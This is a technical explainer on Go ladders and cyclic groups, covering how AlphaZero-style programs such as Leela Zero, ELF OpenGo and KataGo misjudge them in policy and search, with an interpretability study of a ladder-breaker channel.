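# Ladder misreading and cyclic-group blind spots in superhuman Go networks

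## Ladders, liberties and how a Go program picks a move

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Computer programs were weaker than professional players until 2016, but programs built around neural networks have since surpassed the best humans.

Those programs still get some things wrong that an ordinary amateur gets right. Two long-documented examples are the ladder, a forced capturing sequence that can run from one corner of the board to the other, and the cyclic group, a ring of connected stones that an opponent can capture while the program's estimate still shows it winning. Both involve how a program divides work between a network that recognises patterns and a search that tries out moves.

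### Groups and eyes

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group; diagonal contact does not count. An empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

A surrounded group survives by having eyes, which are empty points or areas that it encloses. Suppose Black has surrounded a white group that has a single one-point eye. Black can play into the eye because the stone takes the group's last liberty and captures it. If the group has two separate eyes, a black stone in either one would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because the other eye would still be open. Go players call such a group alive. Much of the skill in Go is knowing many moves in advance whether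 a group will live.

### The ladder and the ladder breaker

The diagram shows the lower left corner of a board. X marks a black stone and O the white stone under attack. The numbers give the order of play, odd for White and even for Black.

```
    A B C D E F G H
 8  . . . . . . . .
 7  . . . . 6 . . .
 6  . . . 2 5 . . .
 5  . . X 1 3 4 . .
 4  . . X O X . . .
 3  . . . X . . . .
 2  . . . . . . . .
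 1  . . . . . . . .
```

The white stone at D4 starts in atari, with D5 as its only liberty. White extends to D5 (move 1) and has two liberties, D6 and E5. Black takes D6, which is atari again. White runs to E5, and Black takes F5. White runs to E6, and Black takes E7, leaving F6 as White's only liberty. Black has to pick the correct side each time. If Black had played E5 on move 2, White would have gone to D6 and had three liberties.

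The same shape recurs every four moves, one line higher and one column further right. On an otherwise empty board, this continues until the edge. White extends for the last time at S19 on move 57, but the edge gives no new liberty there. On move 58, Black plays T19 and removes thirty stones. (Go coordinates skip the letter I, so the last column is T.)

If White has an extra stone at K10, in the middle of the board, the same moves end differently. On move 21 White reaches J10 and connects to the stone at K10, which is called a ladder breaker. The group now has three liberties, Black can fill only one of them, and White escapes. Black's stones, spread along both sides of the diagonal, are left with many weak points where White can threaten two groups at once. White should therefore run when the breaker is present, even though the corner position is the same, because only without the breaker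 does every further move make the loss bigger.

Reading a ladder is not hard for people. A ladder is long but hardly branches, so a player can follow the diagonal by eye and look for a stone in the way. Some ladder breakers are more complicated because they work by threatening something else at the same time, but beginners learn the plain kind early.

### The cyclic group

A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a large closed ring, usually around an opposing group. The rules give it no special status. It needs two eyes like any other group, and it dies when its liberties run out, whether those lie inside the ring or outside. Here is a small one, on a board of 9 lines by 9:

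```
    A B C D E F G H J
 9  . . . . . . . . .
 8  . . X X X X X . .
 7  . X O O O O O X .
 6  . X O X X X O X .
 5  . X O X . X O X .
 4  . X O X X X O X .
 3  . X O O O O O X .
 2  . . X X X X . . .
 1  . . . . . . . . .
```

White's ring has sixteen stones and one liberty, G2. The empty point in the centre, E5, is the last liberty of the eight black stones inside and does not touch the ring. If Black moves first, Black captures the whole ring by playing G2. If White moves first, White can play E5 to capture the stones inside, which gives the ring new liberties. Anyone who counts liberties around the ring will see this. In real games the rings are larger and less regular, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to make KataGo lose them.

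### The programs

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from 30 million positions played by human experts and then from games against itself, and in March 2016 it beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi. Developers outside DeepMind then rebuilt the method as open-source software. *ELF OpenGo*, by Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook, reports that their program won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Leela Zero used computing time donated by volunteers. KataGo's developer, Wu (2020), reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, with about a fiftieth of the computation. *A Study of Solving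 Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still counts KataGo as state of the art among open-source programs.

### From a position to a move

A typical Go position has roughly 250 legal moves, so there are more than 200 trillion possible sequences of six moves. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of them, and it uses its network to choose which.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write AlphaZero's network as (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*), where *s* is the position, **p** is the policy, a probability for each legal move, and *v* is the value, an estimate of the game's result. For Go, the input consists of 17 board-sized grids. Sixteen show each player's stones in the current position and the previous seven, and one shows the colour to move. None gives liberty counts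 or ladder outcomes, although the inputs to AlphaGo's and KataGo's networks do include ladder information.

The network alone already plays strong Go. Wang and colleagues put the KataGo network that they studied, without any search, on a level with a top-100 European player. The rest of the strength comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each descent through the tree is a playout, or visit. It starts at the current position, picks a move, then a reply, and so on until it comes to a position that is not yet in the tree. The search adds that position, runs the network on it, and averages the new value into every position along the way. In KataGo, each step of the descent goes to the move *c* with the highest score on this formula:

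$$PUCT(c) = V(c) + \frac{c_{PUCT}\,P(c)\,\sqrt{N_{all}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

*V(c)* is the average value of all the positions examined so far beneath move *c*. *P(c)* is the probability that the policy gives to *c*. *N(c)* is the number of playouts that have gone through *c*, and *N*<sub>all</sub> is the total for all the alternatives, including *c*. The constant *c*<sub>PUCT</sub>, which Wu set to 1.1, determines the weight of the second term relative to the first. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well, while the second is larger for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as *N(c)* grows. In match play, the program chooses the move with the most playouts when the search ends.

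A move with no playouts has no average value, so KataGo uses the value of the position above it, minus a penalty of up to 0.2. Suppose that somewhere in the tree the policy gives one move 99% and another 1%, and that the favoured move's value stays constant during the search. With Wu's constants, the favoured move gets about 500 playouts before the other gets its first. A search of a few hundred playouts therefore never tries the other move, even if it is the one that matters.

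Long sequences are also hard to search to the end. Wu notes that when all values are equal, playouts spread over the moves roughly in proportion to the policy. In the 58-move ladder, if the policy gives the ladder move 90% at every step, about one playout in 450 reaches the end. At 70%, about one in a billion does. These figures are only a rough guide, because in practice values differ and good results draw more playouts down a line. Still, AlphaZero used 800 playouts per move in training. Unless the policy is nearly certain at each step, the search stops partway along the diagonal, and the program has to rely on the value output to judge an unfinished ladder.

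More search generally helps. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the playouts added about 200 Elo points to ELF OpenGo's final model, which means it would win about three in four games against the same model with half the playouts. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging works because a network's scattered errors tend to cancel over a large part of the tree. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if the network misjudges the same group in the same way in every position of the tree, the average is also wrong.

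### What self-play teaches the network

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself, choosing each move by search. Every position from these games then supplies two lessons. The policy should come closer to **π**, the shares of the playouts that the search gave to each move, and the value should come closer to *z*, the final result. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce

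$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second is smallest when the policy matches the search, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large (its constant *c* is unrelated to the move *c* above). Search usually finds better moves than the raw policy, so training the policy to match the search improves it and gives the next round of search better suggestions to start from. Over many rounds, the network learns to predict results that it once needed search to find.

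The network gets much less information for learning the value than for learning the policy. As Wu points out, a whole game yields one noisy bit, a win or a loss. If a misjudged group in one corner decided the game, that bit doesn't identify the corner. KataGo therefore also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end, so that a mistake about a group produces an error at the group's location.

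Neither lesson covers positions that self-play does not produce. ELF OpenGo trained on about 20 million games, but competent players rarely play out a long ladder, because the side that would lose it does not start it. Large rings are also rare if neither player has a reason to build one.

### How far information travels in one pass

The networks in these programs are convolutional. Each layer consists of channels, which are board-sized grids of numbers. A 3×3 convolution computes the new number at each point from the previous layer's values at that point and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Silver and colleagues consider Go well suited to this design because its rules define liberties by which points are adjacent and work the same way all over the board.

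But a convolution carries information only one point in any direction. These networks are built from repeated residual blocks, each of which applies two convolutions and adds the result to the block's input, so information moves at most two points per block. In the ladder above, the breaker at K10 is six columns from D5, where White has to decide whether to run. It therefore takes six convolutions, or three residual blocks, for that stone to affect what the network computes at D5. Information takes nine blocks to travel from one edge of the board to the other.

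The main KataGo network in Wu's paper grew from 6 blocks to 20, the size that AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo also used. Twenty blocks reach 40 points, twice the width of the board, so distance does not stop the network from taking a far-off breaker into account. How it can use that information is less clear. Its 40 convolutions are fewer than the 58 moves of the full ladder, so it could not replay the ladder in a single pass even at one convolution per move. It needs some shortcut, such as checking the diagonal for stones, as human players do.

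KataGo also sends information across the board through global pooling. At a few places in the network, it takes the average and the maximum of a channel over the entire board and feeds the results back to every point. This lets information travel farther than two points per block, but averaging loses the locations of the values, and whether a ladder works depends on exactly where the breaker is.

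ELF OpenGo had all of this except the pooling, yet its estimate of its chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly during its games against the professionals. Tian and colleagues attribute such drops to weaknesses that include ladders. The professionals gained an advantage in those moments but could not hold it. The researchers also found that the network learned ladder moves slowly during training and never fully mastered them. A program can evidently win 20 games out of 20 while misjudging something that beginners learn early, because the situation is rare or because the program plays well enough afterwards to recover. When does a network's judgement replace reading a position out, and what happens when that judgement is wrong and the opponent knows it?

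## Leela Zero's ladder mistakes, tested on seven of its networks

Programs that learn from self-play learn ladders late. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, lists what the program learned from 4.9 million games against itself over three days, including opening play, capturing races and the endgame. It says that, surprisingly, the program understood ladders only "much later in training", but gives no measurement. After this training, the program beat the AlphaGo version from the Lee Sedol match by 100 games to 0, so learning ladders late did not keep it from winning.

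Tian and colleagues did measure the problem, in ELF OpenGo. They collected 100 games with ladders that their prototype had played on an internet server for Go programs, took from each game the position in which the ladder was decisive, and rotated and mirrored every position to get eight versions of it. Then they ran networks from successive stages of training on these positions and recorded how often the program made a mistake, once with 1,600 visits per move and once with 6,400. (A visit is what the previous section mostly called a playout.)

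The mistake rate fluctuated throughout training. Training ran for 1.5 million steps in three equal stages. The researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to a tenth of its previous value at the start of the second and third stages. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, got worse after a cut, and then recovered. Using 6,400 visits instead of 1,600 generally helped, but the program still made mistakes, even late in training. The sudden drops that Tian and colleagues blame partly on ladders came in games with about 80,000 visits per move. The researchers chose the test positions for their difficulty, so the mistake rate does not measure how often ELF misplays a ladder in an ordinary game.

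The researchers suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited by design to ladders and fall back on memorising particular situations. One way to check this is to give a network the same ladder with and without a breaker and see whether its output changes. A forum user did roughly that with Leela Zero.

### One corner, two ladders

Leela Zero's networks are numbered in chronological order. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, the Australian amateur xela compared seven of them on the corner below, using a modified copy of the program to examine the search. X is Black and O is White.

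```
    A B C D E F G H
 7  . . . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . . . .
 5  . . X O O 2 . .
 4  . . X X O X 1 .
 3  . . . O X O . .
 2  . . . X X O . .
 1  . . . . . . . .
```

This time White is the attacker. White's move at G4 (1) puts the black stone at F4 in atari, and Black can try to escape with F5 (2). The ladder then climbs towards the upper right corner. In one version, White has stones there, at P17 and R16, and the ladder works. If Black keeps running, White captures everything on move 45. In the other version, Black has stones at Q16 and R17. On move 42 Black reaches Q15, connects to the breaker at Q16 and escapes.

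xela gave each version to the networks twice, once with White to decide on G4 and once after G4, with Black to decide on F5. White should start the working ladder and Black should not run from it. In the broken ladder G4 is a mistake, and if White plays it anyway, Black has to run. With seven networks this made 28 tests of 2,000 visits each. The table shows the tests with White to move.

| Network | Blocks | Policy for G4, working ladder | Policy for G4, broken ladder | Visits to G4, broken ladder | Move chosen, broken ladder |
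|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

xela considers H3 probably the best move in the broken case and C3 and C6 acceptable. By that standard the two smallest sizes and the largest pass, while the three networks in between start a ladder that does not work.

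In six of the seven networks, the breaker changes the policy for G4 by at most five percentage points, and in five of those six the change is upward. In network 258, the policy drops from 97% to 3%. Networks 57 and 91 give G4 a policy above 50% whether or not the ladder works, so their correct answers come from search, which finds that the ladder fails. Network 57 needs a little over 500 visits to find this.

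Network 45 chose the right move here, C3, but it also chose C3 in the working ladder, where C3 is a mistake, so its success is less impressive. It gave G4 219 visits in the working ladder and 239 in this position. Its search tried many ladder variations in which White gives atari from the wrong side, and the few visits that followed the ladder correctly stopped 33 moves in. According to xela, this network had trained on about 1.5 million games and could challenge dan-level amateurs, who are strong club players.

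With Black to move in the working ladder, running at F5 is the mistake:

| Network | Policy for F5 | Visits to F5 | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60% | 1,977 | F5 |
| 57 | 31% | 66 | Q16 |
| 91 | 59% | 189 | R15 |
| 116 | 19% | 64 | R15 |
| 157 | 1% | 14 | O3 |
| 173 | 5% | 29 | O3 |
| 258 | none given | 0 | R15 |

Every network except 45 gets this right, and the later ones need less search to do it. Networks 57, 91 and 116 follow the ladder to its end. Networks 157 and 173 reach a correct value after following it for a few moves, and network 258 never searches F5.

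The small networks have to read ladders to the end because their value output helps little before then. In one line of network 91's search, White has chased a black group of 22 stones across the whole board. The group has one liberty left and it is White's turn, yet the value output still puts Black's chance of winning at 69%. After four visits the estimate falls to 17%, and once White plays the capturing move, White's estimated chance is 100%.

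### How network 116 stops halfway

Network 116 has a better value output and a more selective policy than network 91, but it does worse on the broken ladder. The diagram shows where network 116's search stopped.

```
    A B C D E F G H J K L M N O P Q R S T
19  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
18  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
17  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . X . .
16  . . . O . . . . . . . . . . . X . . .
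15  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
14  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
13  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
12  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
11  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
10  . . . . . . . . . O . . . . . . . . .
 9  . . . . . . . . O X X O . . . . . . .
 8  . . . . . . . O X X O . . . . . . . .
 7  . . . . . . O X X O . . . . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . O X X O . . . . . . . . . .
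 5  . . X O O X X O . . . . . . . . . . .
 4  . . X X O X O . . . . . . . . O . . .
 3  . . . O X O . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 2  . . . X X O . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 1  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

White's move G4 has a policy probability of 47% and is visited early in the search. For Black's reply, the policy gives 40% to an invasion of the lower right corner, 31% to one in the upper left, and 6% to F5, the only move that punishes G4, so F5 gets few visits. Those visits follow the ladder quickly, because once Black has started to run, the policy gives a high probability to running on. They reach the position in the diagram, 21 moves into the ladder, where the value output gives White a 79% chance of winning.

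The search averages that 79% into every position above it in the tree, including the one after F5. F5 now has a poor average value for Black and a low policy probability, so the selection formula sends further visits to the corner invasions instead. F5 gets 34 of the 1,852 visits that went through G4. White's average for G4 stays high because nearly all of it comes from lines in which Black never runs, so the program plays G4.

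The search never reached Black's escape at Q15. Each visit adds one position, so getting from F5 to Q15 takes at least 41 visits through F5, even if none of them explores a side variation, and F5 had only 34. From halfway along the diagonal, the search could have avoided the mistake only if the value output had accounted for the black stone ahead, but the value output was wrong.

The previous section's rough calculation, which assumes that every ladder move keeps a fixed share of the visits, applies here too. At 90% per move, 2,000 visits leave about 4 at depth 60, and at 80% practically none. In network 116's broken ladder, the connection at Q15 comes 40 moves after F5. At 90% per move, the 34 visits to F5 would shrink to half a visit by then. If F5 had received all 1,852 visits, about 27 would have reached Q15. In a real search the rate varies from move to move, but the loss of visits at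 a single unlikely reply is enough to stop the search from reading out the ladder.

The policy's preference for continuing to run once a ladder has begun comes from self-play. xela guesses that a reasonably strong Leela Zero no longer runs from ladders that work, so in its training games a stone that has started to run usually escapes, and the network learns that continuing to run is the right move. This helps the search read deeply with few visits, if it enters the ladder at all.

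xela describes networks like 116 as caught at an intermediate stage. Their policy is selective enough to discard unpromising moves quickly, yet it does not register the breaker. A 5-block network such as 57 spreads its visits more widely and finds the escape by trying it.

### What 500 times as much search changes

In principle, search eventually corrects a bad policy, because the exploration term in the selection formula keeps growing for a move that is rarely visited. xela tested this on the working ladder by running network 45 for a million visits, which took less than ten minutes. C3 was still the top choice, with 967,909 visits and a win rate of 37.5%. The correct move, G4, had 13,831 visits and a win rate of 35.4%.

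The formula from the previous section explains why the extra visits did so little. Once one move has nearly all the visits, its exploration term is close to zero. A rival that trails by a margin Δ in average value gets another visit only when its own exploration term makes up that margin, so its visits settle at about

$$N(c) \approx \frac{c_{PUCT}\,P(c)\,\sqrt{N_{all}}}{\Delta}$$

If the gap in win rate between two moves stays fixed, four times as much search gives the lower-rated move twice as many visits, so its share of the total halves. G4's share of network 45's visits fell from 11% after 2,000 visits to 1.4% after a million. The gap narrowed because C3's win rate fell from 43% to 37.5%, while G4's fell less, from 39% to 35.4%.

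Complaints about Leela Zero's ladders had been common around the switch from 15 to 20 blocks, and after seeing network 258's results, xela asked whether a bigger network solved the problem. Another forum user, ez4u, answered with an example from a later network, number 266. When the ladder works, this network correctly prefers G4 for White. Its search then never tries F5 for Black in the first 100,000 visits, which is fine as long as the ladder works. ez4u then added a black stone at P15, which lies in the ladder's path and also threatens White's stones in the upper right. White can settle everything by capturing the stone at F4. For a while Leela Zero's first choice alternated between that capture and Q14, a local answer that leaves the ladder broken. By about 100,000 visits, Q14 dominated.

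ez4u left the program running over dinner. After 1.3 million visits it still preferred Q14, and only three of them had tried F5, the black move that refutes it. When ez4u played F5 on the board by hand, 2,000 visits were enough for White's win rate to fall. The program could work out the consequences of F5 perfectly well once it was looking at the right position, but its policy had all but excluded the move that led there. (KataGo, whose network receives ladder results as input, handled the same situation in 252 visits.)

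Network 266 fails because its search hardly enters the ladder, whereas network 45's search enters it and gets lost in bad variations. A confident policy usually helps by saving visits that a weaker network would waste, but it also keeps the search from exposing the policy's own mistakes. xela concluded from the tests that the policy overrides everything else, and that correcting a blind spot in it takes a massive number of visits.

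Such mistakes also turned up in actual games. *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude* (2020), another thread on the forum, describes a fast game by network 195. At 15 seconds a move, the program had about 3,000 visits, but it needed 11,000 to find that its ladder was bad. The player called it the first ladder delusion in a long time. In *A very simple game*, a discussion on the Online Go Server's forum, a user ran Leela and KataGo through a well-known game in which Lee Sedol played out a ladder. At that user's low visit setting, neither program anticipated the ladder, and their estimated win rates jumped by 49 and 75 percentage points.

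### Which networks could see the breaker

Before the tests, xela expected networks of 20 or 40 blocks to assess the ladder without playing it out, but networks of 5 or 6 blocks to need the whole ladder played out, because information does not cross the board in so few layers. AlphaGo Zero's network, which Leela Zero reimplements, applies one 3×3 convolution before the first residual block and two in every block, so with *n* blocks information can travel at most 1 + 2*n* points. The breaker at Q16 is nine columns and twelve rows from G4, which counts as a distance of twelve because convolutions also carry information diagonally.

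Five blocks reach 11 points, one too few to connect Q16 and G4. The six blocks of network 91 reach 13. Ten blocks reach 21, more than the 18 steps from one edge of the board to the other, and the 40 blocks of network 258 reach 81. By this count, the stone at Q16 can affect what the convolutions compute at G4 in every network except 45 and 57.

Even those two networks could in principle combine information about the corner and the breaker. In AlphaGo Zero's design, as Silver and colleagues describe it, the last layer of the policy output connects every point of the board to every move. Earlier layers could bring the two pieces of information together in the centre, and the last layer could pass the result to G4. A 5-block network would have to learn a rather contrived solution to do this, and the nearly equal policies of 28% and 29%, and of 54% and 57%, are no evidence that either network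 did.

Distance therefore cannot explain the failures of networks 116, 157 and 173. The breaker was well within their range, yet their policy for G4 stayed at the level it had without the breaker. A network must also have learned to pick out, from many distant stones, the one in a ladder's path. Tian and colleagues' suspicion about memorised situations fits these three networks well. It fits network 258 less well, though that network may have memorised something more general.

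### Opposite habits in Leela Zero and ELF

Strong amateurs on the forum had noticed that Leela Zero and ELF made different mistakes. In xela's thread, Uberdude, a British 4-dan, recalled that Leela Zero, around the time of network 157, played as if ladders work and went wrong when they didn't, while ELF did the reverse. Network 157's results match his description of Leela Zero, since its policy gave 93% to starting the broken ladder and 1% to running from the working one.

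In an earlier thread, *Elf OpenGo paper released*, Uberdude (2019) reports that the first version of ELF's network favored running from a working ladder in a professional game. With the second version, the program briefly ranked running first but chose another move after a few thousand visits.

In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, MikeKyle started a discussion of why two programs trained by almost the same method would end up with opposite habits, and compared an unread ladder to a coin toss. A program that recognises the start of a ladder but cannot foresee its end should avoid ladders when it is ahead and seek them when it is behind, because a gamble helps only the side that is losing. A user called moha replied that a network with enough depth and training can learn to predict the outcome of ladders, or it can treat them as dangers that usually favour the opponent and avoid them. Moha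 thought that AlphaGo Zero came closest to predicting them, while ELF was said to avoid them.

For early Leela Zero, moha offered a more specific cause. The project tested each new network in a match against the current one, with volunteers playing the games in parallel, and stopped the match if early results strongly favored one side. Games decided by an early ladder were short, so they tended to finish first. A network that won quickly through ladders therefore had an advantage over one that won slowly, whatever the match's final score would have been. moha adds that Leela Zero's preference for ladders alternated for a time, probably depending on whether the network had seen more ladders won or lost in training.

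moha's last suggestion is that assuming every ladder works can be a sensible policy when a search stands behind it. The policy then needs only to propose the ladder, and the search rejects it if it fails. Networks 57 and 91 behave this way on xela's corner. But the check depends on the defender's reply getting visits too, and a network that treats all ladders as working will give a low policy to running. In network 116 it had sunk to 6%. moha also points out a tension in this account, since training pushes the policy towards the search's choices and so towards ladders that really do work. Besides, the search can check only ladders at or near the current position. One that first appears several moves into a variation gets too few visits.

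The explanation for ELF is weaker. If its network had learned that ladders favour the opponent, the program should avoid both starting ladders and running from them. Yet in Uberdude's example its preferred move was to run, which fits a network that had learned that the attacker's ladder fails, whichever side is attacking. Tian and colleagues also show a game in which ELF, as Black, wrongly evaluated playing a ladder out as a gain, which doesn't fit avoidance either. Nobody in these discussions tested the explanations, and the evidence for the habits themselves is mostly players' impressions, with one or two examples per program.

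### How far the evidence goes

xela's tests are informal. One amateur chose the positions, which come from a single corner sequence, and published tables for three of the four situations. The two versions also differ in more than the breaker, because the stones at D16 and Q4 change colour, and this changes how attractive the moves elsewhere are. The corner itself is close to real play. Another user found nearly the same position in professional games from 1941 and 2001, and xela had only added a stone for each side so that a forcing move there would not clutter the search.

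The policy figure for network 116 is also inconsistent. The table lists 19% for running from the working ladder, but xela gives around 1% for both networks 116 and 157 when describing the search of the same ladder from White's side. The network's policy may vary between evaluations. AlphaGo Zero's search randomly rotates or mirrors each position before evaluating it, and if xela's version of Leela Zero did the same, the policy could vary with the orientation. Small differences between the networks therefore mean little, but the contrast between 1,983 visits and 4 is too large for this to matter.

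The tests also don't isolate the effect of size. The bigger networks came later and trained on more games, and Wu notes that Leela Zero at various points used data from stronger ELF networks. Networks 45 and 57 both have five blocks, but of the two only network 57 handles the working ladder correctly, so training made a difference with size unchanged.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a narrower question on far more ladders. It uses 1,655,000 ladders from games on the Tygem server, and the defender escapes in half of them. The researchers froze the weights of trained networks and trained only a small new output to predict the escape, which can succeed only if the frozen layers already compute something relevant. They then tested it on 166,500 other ladders and agree with Tian and colleagues that AlphaZero-like programs struggle to recognise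 ladders fully. Since the test involves no search, it supports xela's finding about the networks but not the account of how visits dwindle. The evidence for that account is the handful of searches that xela and ez4u examined.

Network 258's success also has more than one possible explanation. Its policy may have fallen from 97% to 3% because the network checked the diagonal, or because it used a cruder rule that ladders towards the upper right fail when Black has stones in that corner. Uberdude proposed moving the black stones left one column at a time until they no longer broke the ladder, to see whether the policy changed at the right point and how sharply. xela agreed to try it. Another way to find out is to look inside the network, where one channel responds to ladder breakers.

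## The part of Leela Zero's network that detects ladder breakers

Leela Zero's policy output learns to predict which moves a search would choose. The network could do this with rules of thumb or by carrying out something like a search in its own layers. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines how the network handles ladders to find out which it does. The network's input contains only the stones and the colour to move, so the network has to work out any information about ladders itself.

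Du studied the strongest Leela Zero network, which has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and 47 million parameters. The network ran without search, so the results concern its policy output after a single forward pass.

### Fifty ladders, with and without a breaker

Du generated the start of a ladder and made two boards from it, one with a breaker and one without. The positions of the ladder and the breaker vary from pair to pair, as does the number of ladder moves already played. Black is always the attacker and always moves next. Du recorded the network's policy output for the move that continues the ladder.

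Over 50 pairs, the natural logarithm of this probability averaged −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one. These correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%, so the breaker lowers the policy for the ladder move by a factor of almost 12. xela had seen a similar drop in network 258, which also has 40 blocks, but only on one corner, where two other stones also changed colour.

### Swapping activations between two boards

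Many of the network's activations, the numbers in its channels, differ between the two boards of a pair, and most of these differences may have nothing to do with the ladder. Du found the ones that matter with activation patching, a technique from research on language models. Du first ran the network on the board with the breaker and stored its activations, then ran it on the board without the breaker, replacing the activations at one chosen place with the stored ones. If the policy for the ladder move dropped, the activations at that place carried information about the breaker that the network uses.

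Du expresses the drop as a share of the whole difference between the two boards:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

If a patch lowers the policy from 39.7% to 10%, the logarithm falls to −2.303 and the effect is (−2.303 + 0.925) / (−3.375 + 0.925), or 56%. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network responds as if the breaker were on the board. Because the scale is logarithmic, an effect of 50% corresponds to a policy of about 12%, well below the midpoint between 39.7% and 3.4%.

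A change in layer 0 spreads into all the later layers, so activation patching measures the combined effect of every route to the output and does not show which routes carry the information. Path patching separates them. Each residual block adds its result to its input, so information can either pass through a block or skip it, and three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. With path patching, Du could change the activations along one path and leave the others unchanged, for example to measure what layer 2 receives directly from layer 0.

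This works cleanly only if the network is a plain sum of contributions, and Leela Zero's is not quite. After each addition it applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Du got around this with some algebra. If a block turns *x* into ReLU(*x* + *f*(*x*)), one can define its contribution as

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + f(x)) - x$$

and the block's output is then exactly *x* + *f̃*(*x*). The network's outputs stay the same, and wherever the ReLU has nothing to cut off, *f̃* equals *f*.

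### Channel 118

Du first tried to measure how much of the network helps judge ladders. Patching the channels one at a time, at every layer, gave 13 channels with an effect below 0.1% and 91 with an effect between 0.1% and 1%. Du reads this as a sign that much of the network is not involved, but the other 152 channels had effects above 1%. Making a complete map would mean choosing among 40 × 256 = 10,240 combinations of layer and channel. The largest such map at the time, for one kind of sentence completion in the language model GPT-2, was drawn from 156 components. Du gave up on a complete map because it would take too much computation and probably not be very informative.

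Path patching was more informative. Layers before layer 10 (Du calls the residual blocks layers and numbers them from 0 to 39) have almost no direct effect on the policy for the ladder move. But the first five or so have a very large effect when paths through later layers are included, so they evidently compute something that the rest of the network uses.

Most of the ladder-breaker detection turned out to be in one channel. Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 has an effect of 79.9%, which, in terms of the dataset's averages, lowers the policy from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel, 244, has an effect of 15.7% when patched in the same layers, which lowers the policy to 27%. The patch on channel 118 replaces 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, about one in 2,000 of those the 40 layers compute.

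The effects of the two patches can't be added to show that these channels account for 95.6% of the judgement, because the channels feed into each other from layer to layer. The experiment also ran in only one direction. It shows that the breaker board's version of channel 118 is nearly enough to make the network reject a good ladder, but it didn't test whether the other version would make the network accept a bad one.

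Channels with the same number in different layers need not be related, so patching "channel 118" across five layers needs some justification. Du found that in Leela Zero, channels and board points mostly keep their content from layer to layer. Some channels hold the positions of one player's stones from the first layer to the last. When Du fed the activations of intermediate layers straight into the part of the network that computes the policy, the output looked like a rough policy even for early layers. By layer 10, the moves with the highest final probability already stood out on the two example boards, but the output as a whole did not come close to the final policy until after layer 30.

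### As early as the breaker's information can arrive

Information spreads at most two points per block, so the breaker on Du's example board needs at least four layers to affect the point of the ladder move. By layer 4, channel 118 differs drastically between the board with the breaker and the one without. Du concludes that the network detects the breaker about as early as it can, with 35 layers remaining.

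For some ladders, detecting the breaker must take more layers. In xela's corner, the breaker was one point beyond the reach of the first five blocks, yet network 258 took it into account. If that network works like the one Du studied, its early layers could at most have marked the breaker's influence somewhere along the diagonal, and later layers would have had to carry it the rest of the way.

Du's study locates the result of the calculation in channel 118 but does not explain how the network computes it. By repeated path patching, Du found 154 layer-channel pairs that help to form channel 118: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. Du admits that "these numbers are not pretty", and together the pairs have an effect of only 31.5%, about 40% of the effect channel 118 has when all paths into it are included.

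Channel 118 also covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, from the upper right to the lower left. The rules of Go are the same when the board is rotated, but a convolutional network isn't built to treat rotated boards the same way, so it has to learn each orientation from its training games. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who contributed to the ladder experiments, looked at the other three directions. Each appears to have its own similar channel, also early in the network and with a large effect. The network plays ladders about equally well in all four directions.

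Du found another case in which orientation matters. The network stores information about passing along the top edge of the board, and Du predicted from its weights that good moves on the third row from the bottom would make it more likely to pass. Among four rotated copies of an artificial position, the pass probability was two to three times as high in the copy with the good moves on that row as in the others. It would therefore be surprising if a network like this had learned a single ladder rule that it applied everywhere.

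### A breaker detector without a ladder

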